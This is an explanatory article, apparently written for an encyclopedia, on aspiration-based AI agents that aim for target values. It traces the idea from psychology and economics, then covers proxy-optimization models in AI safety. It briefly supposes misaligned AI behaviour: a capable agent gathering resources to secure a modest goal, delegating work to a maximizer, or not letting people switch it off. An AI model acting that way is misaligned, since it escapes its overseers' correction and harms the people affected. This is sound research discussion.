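# Aspiration-based AI agents: designs that meet targets instead of maximizing a score

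## Maximizing a score and meeting a target

An aspiration-based agent is an AI system that acts to bring some quantity to a target value, or into an acceptable range, instead of making it as high as possible. For most autonomous agents, designers define a score, usually called a reward or objective function, and the agent searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted score. Since 2023, a small group around Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany, has been working out how an agent could choose its actions without that search. The word "aspiration" was used earlier in psychology and economics, where a person's aspiration level is the result they regard as good enough. In the designs of the 2020s, it means the target itself.

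*SatisfIA*, the proposal the group used to recruit volunteers, describes a user who asks an AI butler for 100 to 150 ml of tea at 70 to 80°C, within ten minutes, using at most one dollar's worth of resources, and with at least a 95% probability of success. The usual way of programming an agent would turn this request into an instruction to make as much tea as possible, as quickly and cheaply as possible, with the highest possible probability of success.

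A weak machine might make much the same tea under either instruction, because it can do little more than boil one kettle. The difference grows with the machine's abilities. A machine given the request with ranges can't improve on 120 ml at 75°C after six minutes, but one told to maximize can always find a larger pot or a cheaper supplier. The 95% threshold matters for the same reason. A butler that had to make success as probable as possible could always add another precaution, such as a spare kettle, whereas one with the threshold can stop once success is 95% likely.

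Making the most tea also conflicts with making it in the least time and at the lowest cost, since more tea takes longer and costs more. A maximizing butler therefore needs a single score that combines millilitres, minutes and cents, and someone has to choose the weights. If the weights are slightly wrong, the plan with the highest score may be far from what the user had in mind. This is the group's main argument against maximization.

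### States, actions and averages

Researchers usually describe a task of this kind as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the agent and its surroundings can be in, the actions open to the agent, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. An agent has to buy apples. From home it can walk to the market, which always succeeds. It can take public transport, which gets it there in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise returns it empty-handed. It can also stay at home all day. At the market it buys either one or two packs of three apples.

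The evaluation metric here is the household's stock of apples. An evaluation metric takes the place of the reward in conventional designs, except that nobody assumes that more of it is better. Other examples from the same post are the global mean temperature, a client's body mass and the position of the agent's right thumb. Each step of the task changes the metric by some amount, and the sum of these changes is the Total.

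A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the probability of taking each action. Five policies for the apple errand involve no randomness on the agent's own part:

| Policy | Possible Totals | Expected Total |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Public transport, one pack | 3 (probability 2/3) or 0 (1/3) | 2 |
| Walk, one pack | 3 | 3 |
| Public transport, two packs | 6 (probability 2/3) or 0 (1/3) | 4 |
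| Walk, two packs | 6 | 6 |

The expected Total is the average of the possible Totals, each weighted by its probability. For public transport and two packs it is 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 0 = 4. Each trip under this policy ends with either six apples or none, but the household would average four per trip over many trips.

Whether meeting a target on average is good enough depends on the task. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer imagine a household that eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep five in reserve. Each week it sets the target at 21 + (5 − x), where x is the number of apples left, so with two left the target is 24. A poor trip raises the next target and a lucky one lowers it, and over many weeks the deviations more or less cancel. Meeting the target on average would help little if the apples were for a cake that had to be in the oven the same evening.

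The agent can also mix policies by chance. Suppose it tosses a fair coin in the morning. On heads it walks and buys two packs, on tails it stays at home, and it sticks to the result all day. The Total is then 6 half of the time and 0 the other half, which makes an expected Total of 3. More generally, if one policy has the expected Total x and another has z, and the agent follows the policy with z with probability p and the policy with x otherwise, the mixture has the expected Total

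(1 − p) × x + p × z.

This is a weighted average of x and z, so it always stays between them, and it takes every value from x to z as p rises from 0 to 1. To hit a target E in that range, the agent sets p = (E − x) / (z − x). With these two policies, a target of 2.5 apples requires heads with a probability of 2.5/6, or about 42%.

It follows that an agent with a correct model of its task can achieve any expected Total between the lowest and the highest that its policies allow, but none outside that range. In the apple market, the range is 0 to 6. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer prove this but warn against using the proof's method to choose actions. An agent tasked with restoring the pre-industrial climate, using global mean temperature as its metric, might randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with odds that give the right average. A target for an average doesn't limit how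 far single results may stray from it. The coin toss and the walk for one pack both have an expected Total of 3, but only the walk reliably brings home three apples. The group's algorithms therefore aim for intermediate actions along the way.

### Four kinds of goal

In a larger market, where the agent can reach any expected Total from 0 to 20 apples, four instructions mark out different parts of the range:

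```
expected Total        0         5         10        15        20
                      |---------|---------|---------|---------|
exactly 10            ....................*....................
between 8 and 12      ................=========................
at least 10           ....................=====================
as many as possible   ........................................*
```

*Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) defines a maximizer as an agent whose decision algorithm takes an objective function, searches for the action with the highest predicted value, and outputs that action. The definition has to include the search because any behaviour maximizes some function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else. If the definition relied on behaviour alone, every agent would be a maximizer.

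A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option at or above a threshold, such as "at least 10". The term comes from Herbert Simon, who used it in the 1950s to describe how people with limited time and knowledge choose. "At least 10" allows every value up to 20, so a satisficer may do exactly what a maximizer does without violating its instruction. The SatisfIA project's website describes the satisficer as an agent that still has an objective function of which more is better, but stops trying to increase it once it is high enough.

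"Exactly 10" and "between 8 and 12" are aspirations in the full sense because they set a ceiling as well as a floor. Both apply to the expected Total, so an agent told "exactly 10" may collect more or fewer than ten apples on a given trip, but averaging twenty would miss the target just as averaging none would. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, treat the satisficer as the special case in which the upper end of the interval is the highest expected Total the agent can achieve.

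A range also leaves the agent more policies to choose from than a maximum does. In the small market, only walking and buying two packs achieves the maximum of 6. If the instruction is "between 2 and 4", three of the five policies in the table qualify, as do an unlimited number of mixtures. The agent needs another criterion to choose among them, and the group proposes safety. Much of the group's argument depends on this freedom to choose. A target close to the limit of what is achievable, such as an expected 5.9 apples, would leave very little of it.

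A target for a probability can also be written as an interval. If the metric is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it does not, its expected value is the probability of the event. Dima and colleagues use this to turn "with a probability of at least 95%" into an interval from 0.95 to 1. The tea request can then become a single metric, which is 1 only if volume, temperature, time and cost all end up within their limits. This is stricter than a range for the average volume. A butler that served nothing on half of the days and 250 ml on the others would average 125 ml, which is inside the range, but its probability of success would be zero because no single serving would meet the request. Since the interval extends to 1, the butler is a satisficer with regard to the probability of success. It may aim for certainty but doesn't have to.

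### Several quantities at once

Most errands involve more than one quantity. The shopping example of Dima and colleagues is to buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples or some of each, for at most one euro per item. Three metrics describe the result: the number of oranges o, the number of apples a, and the cost c in euros. Every combination of the three is a point in a three-dimensional space, and the aspiration is a region in that space:

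o ≥ 0, a ≥ 0, o + a = 10, c ≤ o + a.

The region includes ten oranges for 8 euros, or (10, 0, 8), and two oranges and eight apples for 10 euros, or (2, 8, 10). It does not include five of each for 12 euros. The limit applies to the whole bill, so one orange can cost 1.20 euros if the rest of the fruit is cheap enough.

The region is convex, which means that the straight line between any two points in it lies entirely within it. The basket halfway between the two acceptable ones is (6, 4, 9), ten pieces of fruit for nine euros, and it is also acceptable. A solid cube is convex, but a crescent is not, because the line between its tips passes outside it.

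The designs require the region of acceptable expected Totals to be convex because they may choose between policies by a coin toss. With several metrics, as with one, the expected Total of a mixture of two policies lies on the straight line between their expected Totals, so if the region is convex, a mixture of two acceptable policies is always acceptable. A request for "ten oranges or ten apples, but no assortment" does not meet this requirement. Tossing a fair coin between the two baskets would fulfil the request every time, yet the expected Total would be five oranges and five apples, which the request excludes. Averages of the three metrics therefore cannot express this kind of request.

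The region also removes the need for the exchange rates that caused problems for the maximizing butler. Dima and colleagues stress that the agent never combines the metrics into one value. The user decides on the trade-offs when drawing the boundary of the region, without having to say what an orange is worth in apples or cents. This simplifies shopping, though the user still has to draw the boundary in the right place.

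Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues define aspirations broadly, as constraints on the state of the world, on its course over time or on the probabilities of different courses, and not just as targets for averages. In their example, a spaceship's expected position in a week should be a certain point in space, with a standard deviation of at most 100 km and a speed relative to that point of at most 1 km/h. The group's proofs so far cover only aspirations that set a value, an interval or a convex set for the expected Total.

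### The SatisfIA project

The group's project is called SatisfIA. Heitzig leads it at PIK, in the FutureLab on Game Theory and Networks of Interacting Agents. Its partners are AI Safety Camp and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), through which volunteers join research projects, and the École Normale Supérieure (ENS) in Paris, where some interns have come from. PIK is a climate institute, but it describes the aim of Heitzig's working group as understanding decisions and cooperation in the face of global risks, and it names aspiration-based decision-making among the alternatives to maximizing expected utility. Heitzig says on the Future of Life Institute's page *Jobst Heitzig* that he worked on climate and sustainability until 2023 and left the field out of frustration at the lack of collective action. He has since moved from aspirations to studying how AI systems might disempower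 people.

In spring 2024, SatisfIA consisted of about a dozen people who worked on it a few hours a week. It later had about 15 volunteers and was seeking funding, according to its website. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) collects the group's posts. According to the first post, the work was still exploratory and had produced no clear conclusions, and team members had differing opinions.

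The work may revive only part of Simon's idea, because he was describing people who could not survey all their options, while the new agents calculate in advance what they could achieve. The group can prove that an agent with a correct model meets its target on average, but its claim that such an agent is less likely to take extreme actions needs separate evidence. Critics doubt that an agent with a modest target will act modestly. A capable system might still gather resources to make sure it gets its ten apples, or delegate the shopping to another system that maximizes a score.

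## Aspiration levels in psychology and economics, 1944 to 2001

### Goals after success and failure

Around 1930, students of the psychologist Kurt Lewin in Berlin, among them Ferdinand Hoppe and Tamara Dembo, began to study how people set goals for themselves. Lewin, Dembo, Leon Festinger and Pauline Sears reviewed the work that followed in a 1944 chapter titled "Level of Aspiration". In a typical experiment, a subject repeats a task, such as throwing rings at a peg. After each trial, the subject learns their score and says what score they will try for next. This stated goal is their level of aspiration.

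Each trial has a goal discrepancy, which is the stated goal minus the last score, and an attainment discrepancy, which is the new score minus the stated goal. If a subject scores 6, aims for 8 and then scores 7, the goal discrepancy is +2 and the attainment discrepancy is −1. The subject has improved but will probably feel that the trial was a failure, because the goal is now the standard for judging the result.

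Goals generally rose after success and fell after failure. According to Lewin, a successful person typically sets the next goal somewhat, but not too much, above the last achievement, and so moves upward in steps. But some subjects kept the same goal whatever their scores, and Sears found that children with a history of failure at school often set goals far above or below what they had just achieved.

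The experiments differed so much that their numbers are hard to compare. *A Review of Procedural Variations in Level of Aspiration Studies* lists tasks ranging from arithmetic to college course work and athletics. Some experimenters asked subjects to predict their next score, while others let them choose a level of difficulty. Some told subjects their true scores, while others gave them fictitious scores arranged in advance, which let the experimenters decide who would succeed.

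Lewin and his co-authors also proposed an explanation of how people choose the difficulty of their goals. For each level of difficulty, a person weighs the attraction of success, multiplied by how likely success seems, against the unpleasantness of failure, multiplied by how likely failure seems. The person then picks the level with the best balance, which usually lies between the trivial and the impossible. In this account, people still maximize that balance when they choose their goals.

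### Simon's satisfactory outcomes

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, used the aspiration level to describe choice without maximizing. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) starts from economists' model of a rational person, who faces a set of alternatives. Each alternative can lead to several outcomes, and each outcome s has a pay-off V(s). If the person knows the probability of each outcome, the usual rule is to choose the alternative with the highest expected pay-off. To follow this rule, a person must foresee every outcome, attach a value and a probability to each, and compare all the alternatives. Simon found "a complete lack of evidence" that people can do this, or do, when a choice has any complexity.

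His first simplification is to let V take only two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. The aspiration level is the boundary between them. To choose, the person first looks for a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, and then for an alternative whose possible outcomes all lie in that set.

Simon's rule is strict because its threshold applies to every possible result, while the SatisfIA group's aspirations apply to the average. In the apple errand, with a threshold of three apples, Simon's rule allows walking to the market for one pack or for two. It rules out taking public transport for two packs, because that trip brings home four apples on average but can end with none.

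Simon believed that chess players choose many of their moves this way. In the middle game, a player looks for a line that leads to a clearly won position and drops any line that one of the opponent's replies would spoil. When Simon tried the procedure on two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 of the roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations over the next sixteen moves, eight by each side. These estimates are rough, but they show how much work a player saves by looking for a good move instead of the best one.

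More than one alternative may be satisfactory. Simon proposed that people examine alternatives one at a time and take the first satisfactory one. A chess player who sees a forced mate, for example, plays it without checking whether another move also mates. The choice therefore depends on the order of the search, and Simon had no theory to predict that order for a chess player.

There may also be no satisfactory alternative. Simon addressed this case with the psychologists' finding that goals change. The aspiration level rises if a person finds satisfactory alternatives easily and falls if they are hard to find. A rising level leaves fewer satisfactory alternatives, until there is nearly only one, and a falling level eventually makes some alternatives satisfactory. Simon called this "a vague principle" and gave no formula for it. He added that a person can also respond to failure by looking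 for alternatives they had not considered. The more persistent the person, the more they widen the search before lowering the level.

### Selling a house

Simon's main example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. One objection is that this scale rates $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, although any sensible seller prefers $25,000.

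Simon replies first that the seller may never see the two offers side by side, because offers often arrive one at a time and the seller has to accept or refuse each before the next one comes. "Take the first satisfactory offer" then has an exact meaning, and a seller who refuses $16,000 may never receive $25,000. He also replies that two values may be a good enough approximation if extra money matters less and less to the seller above a certain price.

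In an appendix, Simon derives the acceptance price that maximizes the expected proceeds. On any day, this price equals what the seller can expect to receive by refusing that day's offers and setting the price optimally on all later days. If there is a last day on which the seller will take any offer, the seller can work backwards from it to find the price for each earlier day.

Suppose, for example, that the seller has three days and receives one offer a day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000.

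| Day | Acceptance price | Expected proceeds from this day on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | any offer | $15,000 |
| 2 | $15,000 | $16,000 |
| 1 | $16,000 | $16,667 |

On the third day, the seller accepts any offer, which is $15,000 on average. On the second day, only an offer above $15,000 is better than waiting. The seller therefore receives $18,000 with probability 1/3 and otherwise expects $15,000, which averages $16,000. The acceptance price for the first day is therefore $16,000.

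A seller who accepts the first offer of at least $15,000, and any offer on the last day, can expect $16,333. This is $333 less than the best possible result and $1,333 more than a seller who takes the first offer can expect.

Simon points out that the seller needs virtually complete information about the distribution of offers on all later days to calculate the best price, but then only has to compare each offer with that price. He thought that real sellers start with a high price, watch the offers that come in, and adjust the price until they receive an offer they accept, "without ever making probability calculations".

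### Pay-offs without a common scale

Simon's second simplification concerns choices with several kinds of pay-off. A person comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige, and have no common unit for them. Economists usually solved this with indifference curves, which state how much salary would make up for a worse climate. Simon instead gave each component its own threshold. If V₁, V₂ and so on are the components and k₁, k₂ and so on their thresholds, an outcome is satisfactory if

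Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every component i.

A person might want a salary of at least $5,000 and a climate of at least 5 on a personal scale from 0 to 10. A job with $5,500 and a climate of 6 passes. A job with $9,000 and a climate of 4 fails, and would fail at any salary. As with the fruit basket, the person needs no exchange rate between the components. But the rule can't rank two jobs that both pass, and it rejects a job that barely misses one threshold even if it far exceeds the others.

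Simon applied the same rule to two other situations. In a group, each component can stand for one member's pay-off, so a plan passes only if it meets every member's threshold. When an alternative has several possible consequences, each component can stand for the pay-off from one of them. If all the thresholds are equal, they amount to a guaranteed minimum, and the person needs no probabilities. In all these cases the thresholds are minimums, and Simon had no reason to add maximums.

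### Why Simon gave up the maximum

In his 1955 paper, Simon set out to replace the rationality of "economic man" with one that suits the information and computing power people actually have. He didn't suggest that maximizing is dangerous, or that a person with unlimited knowledge should stop at "good enough".

Simon anticipated the objection that his seller is a maximizer who counts the cost of further search. He wrote that one could calculate the optimal degree of persistence if pay-offs and search costs were measurable in the same unit. His central claim is that people in general don't know these costs and don't have weights for comparing different kinds of pay-off. Without those numbers, a person can't carry out the optimization that includes search costs either. Simon did accept that people may set their limits more or less rationally, as the house-selling appendix shows.

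Simon discussed caution only in a footnote. He had given students and friends a business problem in which one alternative could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with a probability that nobody could compute. They were extremely reluctant to choose only among the given alternatives and tried to invent others that depended less on the uncertain event. Simon reported this as crude evidence that people widen their search, but he didn't use it to build a rule for avoiding ruin.

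Simon thought that definitions like his might suggest approaches to problems far beyond the capacity of existing or prospective computers. His programme later became known as bounded rationality, a term that first appeared in his 1957 book *Models of Man*, according to Competition Policy International's introduction to a reprint of the paper. By the time *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning* (2023) presented learning agents "inspired by satisficing", the motive had shifted from limits on what an agent can compute to concern about what it might do.

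### Selten's aspiration adaptation theory

Economists were slow to take up this kind of theory. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon complained that most people who studied actual decision making came from sociology, psychology and political science, and that prominent economists had placed the subject outside economics. The German economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten were an exception. In 1962 they published aspiration adaptation theory as an account of how firms decide, and Selten restated it more formally in 1998.

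Selten's case against maximizing was more technical than Simon's. Selten (2011) points out in the lecture *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* that the standard theory requires a person's preferences and probability judgements to be consistent. Checking the consistency of a large body of judgements is an NP-complete problem, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Selten concludes that people can't be decision makers of the standard kind, even approximately informed ones with good intentions.

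In his theory, a decision maker has several goal variables, such as profit and market share, and never merges them into one utility. Each variable has a scale with a limited number of steps. An aspiration level consists of one value for each variable, so the possible aspiration levels form a grid. The decision maker doesn't know at first which points are feasible, but can check any particular one. At each point, an urgency order determines which goal to raise first, and the retreat variable is the goal to lower if the point turns out not to be feasible.

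The following grid, with invented numbers, shows a firm's search. The firm can achieve the points marked with "o" or a number, but not those marked with "x".

```
market share
   25%       o      x      x      x
   20%       o      o      x      x
   15%       o      2      3      x
   10%       o      1      o      x
            ---------------------------
             2      4      6      8     profit (millions)
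```

The firm starts at point 1, with targets of 4 million for profit and 10% for market share. Market share is the more urgent goal, so the firm raises that target to 15% and finds that point 2 is feasible. Now profit is more urgent, and the firm moves to point 3, with targets of 6 million and 15%. Raising the profit target to 8 million is infeasible, and so is raising the share target to 20%, so the firm stops and carries out the plan for point 3.

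Next year's search begins at point 3. Suppose costs have risen, and the firm can now achieve a share of 10% with a profit of 4 million, or 20% with 2 million. Point 3 is no longer feasible. If profit is the retreat variable, the firm lowers its profit aspiration to 4 million, which is still infeasible at a share of 15%, and then to 2 million, which is feasible. It then tries to raise its aspirations again and ends with a profit of 2 million and a share of 20%.

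In the first year, the firm could also have ended with 4 million and 20%, or with 2 million and 25%. A firm with a utility function would compare these points with point 3. Selten's firm never does, because it stops once it reaches a feasible point that it can't improve in any single goal. But it is closer to a maximizer than Simon's house seller is, because it raises one goal after another until it reaches the limit of what is feasible, instead of stopping at a level that was good enough to begin with.

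Selten and his colleagues tested the theory with two computer games. In one, participants ran a monopoly for 50 periods. They knew the direction of effects, such as that of advertising on demand, but not their size. They could choose their own goal variables and set a target for each. In the other, they ran a financial institution without knowing the default rates, and it would very probably face at least one crisis.

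Participants used more than one goal in 92% of the periods in the monopoly and 91% in the financial game. The theory predicts that they raise exactly one target when the current combination is feasible and improvable, lower exactly one when it is infeasible, and go on to the next period when it is feasible but not improvable. Selten reports that these predictions did well, even after he corrected for the share of possible changes they allow. In the monopoly, the software told participants whether their targets were feasible and improvable, which made adjusting them easier than it would be in a firm. The results therefore support the theory's account of how people move their targets, but provide little evidence about how people would discover what is achievable.

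The financial game also had a control group of participants who chose investments directly and could not set goals. This group took more and more risk as calm periods went by, while participants who set goals kept their exposure steadier. One available goal was the highest default rate at which the institution would remain solvent, which participants could set without estimating the probability of a crisis. Selten thought having to set such a goal reminded them that calm periods had taught them nothing about a crisis.

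### Aspirations in repeated games

In the theories of Simon and Selten, people know something about their alternatives before they choose. In other models, they know almost nothing and learn only from the pay-offs they receive. Jonathan Bendor, Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray studied this kind of learning in two players who play the same game with each other many times. They took the learning rule in *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* (1994) from mathematical psychologists of the 1950s. By 2001, when they published an overview, there was a family of such models.

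Each player chooses each action with some probability. A player becomes more likely to repeat an action if its pay-off exceeds the aspiration level, and less likely if the pay-off falls short. In a simple version of the rule, a success moves the probability of the chosen action one fifth of the way towards 1, and a failure moves it one fifth of the way towards 0. A probability of 0.6 would rise to 0.68 or fall to 0.48. The players don't calculate anything about each other and don't need to know the rules of the game.

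The Prisoner's Dilemma shows what this can lead to. With typical numbers, the pay-offs for player 1 and player 2 are:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player more whatever the other player does, so two maximizers who play once both defect and get 1 each. Suppose instead that two learning players have been cooperating and both have an aspiration level of 3. Player 1 defects by accident and gets 5, which exceeds the aspiration, so player 1 becomes more inclined to defect. Player 2 gets 0, is dissatisfied, and also becomes more inclined to defect. Before long, both defect in the same round and get 1 each. Both are now dissatisfied with defecting and drift back to cooperation. Neither player planned any of this, though to an observer it looks as if player 2 punished player 1.

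This works only because the same two players keep meeting. If each met a new partner from a large population every time, no one would respond to a defector's gains, and defection would spread.

Bendor and his colleagues require each player's aspiration level to equal the player's long-run average pay-off. This condition excludes very little, since two players who always defect and aspire to a pay-off of 1 also satisfy it. *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1998) therefore also requires stability, meaning that play must eventually return to where it was after a single small disturbance to one player's probabilities.

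Broadly, two kinds of fixed outcome pass this test. One is an efficient outcome, where neither player could do better without the other doing worse. The other is a protected Nash equilibrium, where a player who changes their action alone would lose by it and can't hurt the other player. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example. A player who tries cooperating gets 0 and soon stops, while the partner gets 5 and has no reason to change. Mutual cooperation is the only other stable fixed outcome in that game. Where two players end up depends on their starting aspirations.

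In *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (2001), players keep their aspiration level fixed for a round of many plays, then adjust it by the difference between their average pay-off and that level. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving aspirations and cooperation*, use a cruder rule, in which a player switches to the other action only if the pay-off was below the aspiration. Bendor and colleagues acknowledged in 1994 that other plausible rules would lead to different dynamics, and that they had no general grounds for preferring their own.

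Players in these models judge past results against their aspiration level, but they don't aim for it. A pay-off far above the level reinforces an action at least as strongly as one slightly above it. Cooperation between satisfied players also need not benefit anyone else. When Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray applied their model to firms that compete on price or quantity without capacity limits, the only stable fixed outcome was maximal collusion, at the expense of customers.

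## The case against maximizers and the first alternatives in AI safety

Simon objected to maximizing because people can't do it, but AI safety researchers worry about machines that can. A capable machine will find the highest value of whatever function its designers wrote down. Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Companies that run video and news feeds, for example, rank posts by engagement because clicks are easier to measure than the value of what people read or watch. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) links such rankings to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarization.

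Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, separates four forms of the law. Take test scores as a proxy for education. The pupil with the highest score was probably also lucky on the day, so picking the top scorer selects for luck as well as knowledge (regressional). Coaching in exam technique raises scores without teaching the subject (causal). Scores may track education well across ordinary schools but mean little in a school that only practises old exam papers (extremal). Once funding depends on scores, some schools will falsify them (adversarial). The forms tend to appear in roughly this order as optimization becomes more powerful. Testing a measure in advance is a poor way to catch the adversarial form, because anyone who plans to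 manipulate the measure has a reason to wait until testing is over.

### A model with limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when pursuing an incomplete proxy does harm. In their model, the state of the world s is a list of L numbers, called attributes, each with a lowest possible value. A human's true utility U rises with each attribute. Limited resources impose a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, and C also rises with each attribute, so beyond some point one attribute can grow only if another shrinks. The human can't write down U in full and gives a robot a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes. The robot then changes the world bit by bit, by any route, until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows.

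Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The designers can measure revenue and, with some effort, engagement quality, so the proxy is the sum of those two. The table below shows one way the attributes could change, starting from invented values. No attribute can fall below 0.

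| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the robot uses spare capacity, and both columns on the right rise. From the second row on, it can raise the proxy only by taking resources from diversity and well-being. In the last step, the proxy rises by 0.14 and true utility falls by almost 2.

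If its course converges, the robot always ends up driving the attributes the proxy omits to their lowest values. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could improve the proxy further by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

How bad this is depends on how low the unmentioned attributes can go. Take two attributes, x and y, with true utility x + y, the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and a proxy that counts only x. The best state has both attributes at about 3.32 and a utility of about 6.64. The robot instead lowers y as far as possible:

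| Lowest possible y | Final x | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

The sacrifice of y buys almost nothing after the first row, but the robot makes it anyway.

The main theorem gives the condition under which this can happen with every incomplete proxy. For each level u, the states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have a true utility of at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Where the condition holds, pursuing any incomplete proxy ends with a true utility of u or less, however low u is, as long as some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Where it fails, some incomplete proxies avoid this outcome. For example, if the constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and true utility is x + 2y, a robot that pursues only y does the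 right thing, because a unit of y uses as much of the limit as a unit of x and is worth twice as much. The condition typically holds if each attribute matters less, or becomes harder to raise, as it increases.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, both of which leave the robot a maximizer. The robot could hold all unmentioned attributes constant. Every gain in a suitable proxy would then be a real gain, but the robot would have to protect things nobody has told it about. Alternatively, the human could regularly replace the proxy with one built from the attributes that currently matter most. This works if the robot changes the world slowly enough, wastes no resources and doesn't prevent the human from changing its instructions.

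### Neth's objections to the condition

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper about the same model, Neth (2026) agrees that maximizing a proxy tends to end badly but argues that compactness is the wrong explanation. The example with x and y is his, and it shows why compactness is too weak an explanation. When y can't go below 0, true utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at x = 2 and y = 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish a harmful proxy from a mildly useful one. The theorem shows only that the harm would be great if the lower limits were low enough, and they may not be.

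The compactness assumption is also too strong, because no utility function with a lower bound can satisfy it. For example, a function that levels off at both ends can rank all states in the same order as x + y. If it replaces x + y, the robot does the same damage, but the theorem no longer applies.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, a maximizer must eventually leave the world worse than it found it, because it drives all unmentioned attributes to their minimum. The condition holds for the start at (3, 3) and fails for the start at (2, 2), as it should. It requires only a ranking of states, not a measure of how much better one is than another.

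All these results concern the long run, and neither paper shows how quickly the damage comes. The models also keep the set of feasible states fixed, so the robot can't invent a better way of using the same resources. Neth doubts that changing proxies would help, because people use proxies where they can't measure what matters. He also considers a cautious variant, "chill optimization", in which people let the system run until things get worse and then stop it. This works only if they notice the decline in time and the system lets them switch it off.

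In this model, a target removes the pressure to reduce diversity and well-being, but it doesn't protect them. Suppose the content robot has to bring its proxy to exactly 10. It could stop in the second row of the table, which is the best possible state. It could also stop with revenue and engagement quality at 5 and diversity and well-being at 0, where true utility is only 10.

### Two models of wrong estimates

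Heitzig and Simon Dima published two further models in July 2024, as part of Heitzig's collection of posts. In these models, the agent has a complete list of what matters but the wrong numbers.

In the first model, an agent spends a household's budget on several goods. Good j has a true value cⱼ, and the household's utility is the sum of cⱼ × log(xⱼ), where xⱼ is the amount of good j. Under the logarithm, each further unit is worth less, and utility falls without limit as any amount approaches zero. The best plan is to spend on each good in proportion to its value. The agent, however, knows only estimates of the values and spends in proportion to those. If pⱼ is the right share of the budget for good j, qⱼ the share the agent chooses, and C the sum of the true values, the lost utility is

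C × Σ pⱼ × log(pⱼ / qⱼ).

With true values of 3 and 6 and estimates of 0.2 and 1.2, the agent spends one seventh of the budget on the first good instead of one third. The loss is 9 × (1/3 × log(7/3) + 2/3 × log(7/9)), or about 1.03, which is as bad for the household as losing 11% of its budget. As the estimate for one good approaches zero, the loss grows without limit.

Even if maximizing leads to a loss, any other rule might lose more. Heitzig and Dima therefore tested whether a budget slightly below the top of the agent's ranking does better than the one at the top. They drew true values at random, multiplied each by a random error, and ranked about 1,000 random budgets by estimated and by true utility. When a typical error was a factor of about 3, true utility rose on average with the estimated rank up to the top, so maximizing was the best rule. When it was a factor of about 20, true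 utility rose until about rank 950 and then fell sharply, so an agent that always took the budget at the 95th percentile would have beaten the maximizer. The effect was stronger with fewer goods and with goods of similar value.

In both cases the agent took its estimates at face value. Heitzig and Dima expect that an agent with correct beliefs about how its errors arise would not show the effect, while one with incorrect beliefs might. Their evidence against maximizing therefore applies to agents that are unaware of large errors in their estimates.

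The second model imitates systems that learn preferences from human feedback. A person cares about five quantities, each between −1 and 1, and ranks 20 example states, making small random mistakes. The agent looks for the simplest utility function that fits the ranking. In 100 simulations, Heitzig and Dima let it choose the state it rated highest among 1,000 new ones. Judged by the person's actual preferences, its choice was among the best 100 in about a quarter of the runs, but among the worst 200 in another quarter.

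A random choice would land among the worst 200 options 20% of the time, so the agent's 25% over 100 runs could easily be chance. A random choice would also land among the best 100 only 10% of the time, and the agent did better than that. The task was also extreme, since the true utility function had about a thousand coefficients, and 20 ranked examples can't determine them. The model is better evidence that a maximizer can make large errors than that maximizing is worse than choosing at random.

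### Why a satisficer might become a maximizer

If maximizing is the problem, a satisficer looks like an obvious solution. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that it isn't one. His satisficer has a utility function and is content once the expected utility reaches a threshold. If utility is the number of paperclips and the threshold is 9, the agent can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. The argument has four steps:

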